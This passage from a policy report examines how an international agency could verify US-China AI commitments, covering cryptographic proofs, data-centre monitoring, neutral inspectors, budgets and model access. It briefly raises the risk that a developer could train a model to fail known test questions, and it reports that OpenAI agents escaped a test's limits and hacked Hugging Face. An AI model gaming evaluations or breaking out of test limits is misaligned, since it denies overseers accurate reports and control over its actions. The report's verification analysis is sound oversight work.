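The channel could still grow. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, and a joint review after each incident. The format comes from the two countries' existing consultations on encounters between their ships and aircraft. An institute would fit well in a technical subgroup, where its staff could explain how a model behaved without representing their government on anything else. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China considers a "sweeping cooperation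 framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow work like this, including technical exchanges on evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Sheehan (2026) likewise recommends a modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel".

### Checks that rivals could accept

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the United States and China could go in checking each other's promises. The Safe AI Forum, the non-profit behind the IDAIS meetings, published it on 24 November 2026. The paper's twelve contributors come from China, the United States and Europe. They include the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, and Jeffrey Ding, an American expert on China's technology policy.

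They first look at how governments can turn a broad goal, such as developing AI responsibly, into a claim that somebody can check, such as "no training run in this data centre exceeded 10²⁵ operations in March". They then discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches to verifying such claims. They regard these approaches as complementary and say the methods vary in maturity.

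Oversight by inspectors, auditors and regulators is the most familiar approach to verification, but it raises the question of whether the United States and China could both join. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, does not cover how the two countries would confirm that each other's domestic enforcement works. It also warns that law, commerce and sovereignty may become obstacles before technology does. The survey relies on a single analysis for its estimate that governments can detect a hidden facility with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, such a facility would reach 10²⁵ operations in under twelve days. The two governments would therefore need some access to each other's known sites as well as intelligence about unknown ones.

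Proof uses mathematics to reduce how much the checker has to take on trust. Lawfare describes the basic idea: one party runs agreed code on its private data and shows the result, and the other can be certain that the right code ran on the right data without seeing the data. For an AI model the steps might look like this:

1. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, which commits it to one exact version without revealing it.
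2. The two governments agree on the test questions and the scoring program.
3. The developer runs the test and produces a proof that this model gave this score.
4. The rival government checks the proof.

Dong, at Tsinghua, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, and adds that developers could keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Such a proof rules out a forged score, but the developer might still have a second model that it never fingerprinted. Producing proofs for very large models also takes far more computation than running the models. If the developer sees the test questions in advance, it can train the model to fail them.

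Infrastructure means equipment in or around the data centre that records what the chips are doing. The obvious objection is that Beijing would suspect an American-made monitor of spying, and Washington would suspect a Chinese-made one of reporting false data. The fingerprinting paper that quotes Vance proposes to avoid this by recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on any processor that both sides must trust. Harack and colleagues offer a related answer with their jointly checked data centre.

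This is why Shih and colleagues pay attention to research that both sides trust. If American engineers alone designed a monitor, Chinese engineers would have to take it apart before trusting it, and might never finish checking it. Joint development lets each side look for hidden functions from the start.

Shih and colleagues draw on lessons from past cooperation, which has had mixed results in arms control. In the 1990s American nuclear weapons laboratories and Chinese institutes worked together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and demonstrated a system in Beijing in 1998. The programme collapsed soon afterwards, when a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. Technical staff had cooperated without a treaty, but nothing protected their work from the political dispute. Lim and Kok report that accusations of AI theft are already causing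 difficulties in the present talks.

Both countries have also accepted foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an international agency inspects chemical plants in the United States and in China. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection of another, and the American law implementing the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. An AI agreement that both countries would sign might well contain a similar right of refusal, and a government would be tempted to use it for its most sensitive data centres.

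Shih and colleagues say that any practical arrangement will need testing and the involvement of "relevant public authorities" as well as industry. On the American side, CAISI is the natural authority for testing models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its bilateral dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, while countries with institutes build technical capacity for verification together. This would avoid inviting China into the Network, which could then develop tools before anyone had settled the question of membership. The risk is that China would receive finished tools designed by America's allies, whereas the case for joint research is that each side needs to help design them.

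### Verifiers from countries without frontier companies

*AI needs trust*, published in September 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, proposes drawing inspectors from countries without frontier AI models. A country that hosts frontier companies could go easy on them, or use an inspection to learn how its rivals train their models. Australia has no frontier models, so it has no national champion to protect and no advanced programme that would benefit from stolen secrets. The article concludes that countries in this position can take the political lead on verification.

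The article concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust Australia equally because of its alliance with the United States. It understates this problem. Australia exchanges intelligence with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, so a Chinese company would worry more that an Australian inspector's notes might reach those governments than about Australian competitors. However, the article recommends Australia only as a credible contributor to a multilateral body, and does not suggest that it could referee alone.

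The precedent for the proposed agency is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. The negotiators worked by consensus, so one state could block the text. Australia broke the deadlock by taking the draft to the UN General Assembly. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a relevant precedent for whether the United States and China could both join an AI agency. It has never come into force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and both countries have signed but not ratified it. A preparatory commission in Vienna runs the monitoring system anyway, and its stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. The commission gives the data to the signatories and leaves each to judge whether an explosion was nuclear, so the United States and China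 can take part without accepting anyone else's verdict. More intrusive on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

An AI agency could begin in the same way, with shared measurements and no power to pass judgement. Its measurements would be harder to collect, though, because a meter on a data centre's power supply needs the owner's permission, whereas the shock wave from an underground explosion crosses borders without the host government's consent. The Lowy article mentions early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish training from other computation. Australia has 160 data centres where such methods could be tested, and 90 more in development.

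Countries without frontier companies also have fewer people who understand frontier training. The Australian institute advises the government but has no specific AI law behind it and no explicit mandate for verification. A separate office handles Australia's nuclear and chemical obligations, and the article proposes that the two plan a research programme together. The institute gets access to advanced models partly through an agreement with Anthropic on joint safety evaluations, so an inspector trained there might have gained much of their experience through a company they would later inspect.

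Britain and Norway faced a similar gap in knowledge when they studied how to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads. From 2007 their scientists worked out how Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, could check that a sealed container held a warhead without learning how to build one. They jointly designed a detector that measures radiation and displays only a green or a red light. Norway could judge the result without having a weapons programme, but it needed to help design the device. Something similar may be possible for AI, if a test can show an inspector only whether a training run stayed under the limit.

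Within the Network, Singapore looks like a better candidate than Australia. It has close ties with both powers and no treaty alliance with either, and the head of its institute signed the Venice statement alongside Chinese scientists. But it is too small to supply an inspectorate by itself. A workable team would probably need American and Chinese members, because neither government would rely on a finding its own people had not seen. The majority would probably need to come from countries such as Singapore, Kenya or Brazil. Each power would presumably want the right to reject individual inspectors, as states can under nuclear safeguards. If Beijing used that right against inspectors from every American ally, the British institute's testers, who are among the most experienced in the Network, could work only on the American half of the inspections.

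## Who would pay, and do the institutes have enough staff and access?

Britain spends more than three times as much on its institute as the United States, Canada and Australia together spend on theirs. An international body that took its money and staff from the existing institutes would therefore start out largely British. The figures are patchy because governments count different things over different periods, and data for the EU's AI Office and Japan are limited. The table converts amounts to US dollars at rough 2026 rates (A$1 = $0.70, C$1 = $0.72, €1 = $1.17). The sterling rate comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which put £120 million at $161 million.

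| Institute | Budget | US dollars | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A$120m a year (press report, 2026) | $84m a year | Over 100 technical staff (year to March 2026) |
| Britain, new money | £120m, period not stated (October 2026) | $161m in all | |
| United States | $11.0m a year (June 2026); $28.0m requested for 2027 | $11m a year | No figure |
| Canada | C$50m over five years (2024) | $7m a year | No figure |
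| Australia | A$29.8m over four years from 2025–26 | $5m a year | No figure |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m to set it up (2024) | $54m, once | More than 125 (2025), many of them lawyers and policy staff |
| Japan | Unclear (2024) | Unclear | About 30 (late 2025) |

The British annual figure comes from Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, a report on a hearing at which Australian senators asked why their own institute had so little money. The figure for the new money comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, the new money would add about $54 million a year, roughly two-thirds of the British institute's current annual budget.

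CAISI's budget may soon more than double. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), by the heads of NIST's budget and policy offices, puts the current budget at $11.0 million and the request for the 2027 financial year at $28.0 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress, gives CAISI's current budget as $10 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026). Congress was still working on the budget in June.

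Canada's C$50 million dates from its institute's launch, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Australia announced A$29.9 million for its institute, while the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* lists A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. Only A$3.5 million of the four-year total fell in the first year, when the institute was still hiring.

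The EU figure is money the Commission moved from existing budgets in 2024, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. The report could not establish a figure for Japan. In December 2025 the Japanese government said it would double its institute's staff, with an eventual target of about 200.

### The IAEA as a yardstick

In the mid-2020s, the IAEA allocated roughly €160 million (about $187 million) a year from its regular budget to safeguards and had between 250 and 300 inspectors. The four annual budgets in the table add up to $107 million, a little over half the IAEA's safeguards allocation.

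Money need not be the obstacle. A worldwide nuclear inspectorate costs less than the model credits, worth up to £200 million ($268 million), that OpenAI and Anthropic are providing to a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity.

Neither the institutes' budgets nor the IAEA's can show what an AI inspectorate would cost. The institutes spend much of their money on research, grants and computing, and none of them sends inspectors abroad. The IAEA knows what it is looking for and has refined its methods over six decades, while some of the equipment for checking chips does not exist yet. Engineers who understand frontier training also cost much more to employ than most inspectors.

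The agency's tasks give a better idea of how many staff it would need. If it visited 50 large data centres four times a year, and each visit took four people five days, its inspectors would spend a total of 4,000 days a year in the field. IAEA inspectors spend about 14,000 days a year in the field, or around 50 each, so at their pace the AI agency would need about 80 inspectors. It would also need analysts, equipment builders and model testers. Permanent monitoring of every site, which MIRI's draft comes close to requiring, would take several times as many people.

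### Who would pay

In the simplest arrangement, each institute would keep paying its own staff and lend their time, as institutes in the Network do now. Governments would need no new budget or treaty. But the governments that paid the most would have the most influence, and Britain accounts for almost four-fifths of the $107 million. The body's findings would look British, even if other countries had signed them. A government could also withdraw its staff at any time.

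Voluntary contributions would at least create a shared fund. Canada's institute has already paid into another institute's programme. In July 2025 it signed a C$1 million partnership on alignment research with the British institute, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. That is a tenth of Canada's average annual budget for its institute. Companies have also paid into the British institute's Alignment Project. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million and Microsoft also contributed, which brought the fund to over £27 million for research in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

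Gifts like these do little harm when they fund published research. An inspectorate couldn't safely take a fifth of its income from a company it inspects, because the company could stop paying after a bad report. Model credits raise a further problem, because a laboratory that builds its methods on a company's products may come to depend on that company.

Assessed contributions are compulsory payments that members agree to when they join an organisation, usually by treaty. The UN sets each state's share every three years, based on national income. It reduces the shares of poor and heavily indebted countries and caps every share at 22 per cent. The Network could use this scale, but the EU has no UN rate because it is not a state. Under the UN climate convention, the EU pays a flat 2.5 per cent of the secretariat's core budget, and the table below uses the same rate for the EU. The table divides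 a hypothetical budget of $100 million a year, using rounded UN rates for 2025 to 2027.

| Member | UN rate (per cent) | Share, in $ million | Share if the United States pays at most 22 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0 | 48.6 | 22.0 |
| Japan | 6.9 | 15.2 | 23.5 |
| Britain | 4.0 | 8.8 | 13.6 |
| France | 3.9 | 8.6 | 13.3 |
| Canada | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| South Korea | 2.3 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
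| Australia | 2.0 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Singapore | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Kenya | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| EU | none | 2.5 | 2.5 |

After the EU pays its $2.5 million, the nine states would split the remaining $97.5 million. Their rates add up to 44.14, so each point would cost about $2.2 million. The United States would owe $48.6 million, more than four times what it spends on CAISI. Congress, which found $10 million for its own institute, is unlikely to vote that much for a foreign one. The UN's ceiling would cut the American bill to $22 million, but Japan would then pay more than the United States, and Australia would owe more than it spends on its own institute. If China joined, with a rate of about 20, the uncapped American share would fall to about $33 million and China would pay about $30 million, a near-equal split that would suit an agency that has to satisfy both governments.

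Assessed contributions give an agency a legal claim to its members' dues, but members can still pay late. The United States has often paid the UN late, and the UN can do little except suspend a member's vote in the General Assembly once that member owes two years' dues.

Charging AI companies fees would spare taxpayers the cost of the agency. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, gets more than 90 per cent of its income from people who use its patent and trademark services, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses. An international agency has no power to tax, so member states would have to collect the fees under their own laws and pass them on. A levy of 0.1 per cent on companies with combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million, enough to cover the hypothetical budget.

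How governments design the fee matters as much as its size. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the ratings turned out far too generous. An AI company that pays per test and can choose its tester has the same influence over the tester. It has much less if it owes a fixed levy whatever the result. States could also contribute according to the computing power on their territory, much as members of the International Maritime Organization contribute mainly according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets. But a state would then pay more for every chip it declared, which would give it a reason to under-declare in a scheme that depends on honest declarations.

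### What access the institutes have now

A bigger budget would not by itself give an institute access to a company's unreleased models. CSIS compared the institutes with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests and rates new cars. That agency buys its cars from dealers, so manufacturers cannot withhold them. Institutes cannot buy unreleased models with their safeguards removed, because nobody sells them.

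Britain's institute has gone furthest in securing access by agreement. DSIT (2026), the science department, reported that the institute had signed access agreements with the major frontier developers and tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. That is about one a month since it opened. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release.

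In the same exchange, a peer complained that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make those two models unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. The Commerce Department had imposed the restriction through export controls on 12 June, and the models did not return until 1 July. Such an order, read literally, also covers the British institute's foreign staff and would cover most of the staff of an international agency.

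The episode also shows how the voluntary American framework for early access works in practice. The administration can order a model withdrawn, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at its request. Companies have to weigh this when deciding whether to volunteer. In October, Lawfare, a website on national security law, described the result as a de facto licensing system. The request that cut off the British institute in September fits the same pattern, since other governments got access only after Washington had finished. According to The Information, a technology news site, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders cannot check which models went through it or what the reviewers found.

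Smaller institutes have narrower arrangements. Canada's institute has a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian developer. Australia's agreement with Anthropic also involves the American, British and Japanese institutes, as the Lowy Institute noted, so it depends on partners with better access.

In July OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Britain's AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what companies had to report after such an incident.

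The EU's AI Office is the only member of the Network with a strong legal right of access to models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If a developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, the Commission can test the model through the developer's interface or with access to the source code. Companies that refuse risk fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. This is promising for seeding an international agency, because testers from other institutes could in principle work under European legal authority without a new treaty. However, the right covers only models on the EU market, and the Act excludes military systems.

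The AI Office has been slower to build a team of testers. The Centre for Future Generations found that it still had no head for its safety unit more than 104 days after the office launched in 2024, whereas the British institute had recruited well-known researchers within 81 days. The think tank concluded that the AI Office might do better to enforce the law and leave risk assessment to a new scientific body. If that is still true, the most useful partnership in the Network would have British testers work under the EU's legal powers.

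### What an inspector would need

If the British institute sent two engineers to a data centre in Texas to check whether anyone was training a model above an agreed limit, they would have no right to enter unless the United States granted it by treaty or invitation. They would also need legal immunity, or the operator could sue them over what they wrote down. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, so the engineers might need a licence to look at some of the equipment.

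Once inside a data centre, inspectors would have to identify chips by serial number, read power and network records, and judge whether the traffic between machines looks like training. Network engineers and data-centre operators know how to do this, but most model testers don't. The engineers would need measuring equipment that both they and the operator trust. Somebody would also have to decide what happens if the operator refuses access.

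Even in Britain, the institute has little existing authority to inspect data centres. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025, brings data centres under cyber-security regulation. Inspectors with those powers would check how well a site resists attackers, and would have no reason to check what its chips were computing. The Lowy Institute suggests starting with voluntary pilots in which data centres install monitoring equipment and let researchers in. The AI institute's staff could learn a good deal from these pilots before they had a legal right of entry.

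Inspecting a foreign company is also difficult because its weights, code and training records may be in several countries. A British inspector cannot require anything from a Californian parent company, but the EU can to some extent, because it controls access to a market the company wants.

### Whose staff could go

By a rough calculation, most institutes could spare few people. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year with equipment and overheads, Australia's first-year budget would pay for eight, Canada's average budget for 24 and CAISI's for about 37. The actual numbers are probably lower, since some of the money goes on grants and computing. With eight specialists, Australia would lose a quarter of its team by lending two.

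Britain could lend ten testers for a year, less than a tenth of its technical staff, and the new money should make this easier. But this is a bad time to ask, because in July the government began merging the science department into a larger one. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. CAISI could spare people if Congress grants the $28 million, but the request gives it other priorities, including the analysis of Chinese frontier models and American "marketplace dominance". Japan could lend staff later if its institute grows to 200 people. The AI Office needs its technical staff for enforcement.

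An inspectorate, governments and companies would all be recruiting from the same small pool of experts. Onwurah's letter also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing a public research funder while taking a senior role at Anthropic. People with this expertise move easily between governments and companies, so an inspectorate would need rules about which jobs its staff may take after they leave, and salaries high enough for them to accept those rules.

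The smaller institutes might do better to send people to the British institute for training than to staff an agency directly. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, argued for raising the Australian institute's budget to as much as A$100 million a year, which would put it close to Britain's. Until Australia makes an increase like that, the most useful staff it could lend might come from its nuclear safeguards office, which knows how to receive foreign inspectors and already researches verification techniques with universities. They could teach an AI agency how to run an inspection, and the AI institute would keep all its testers.
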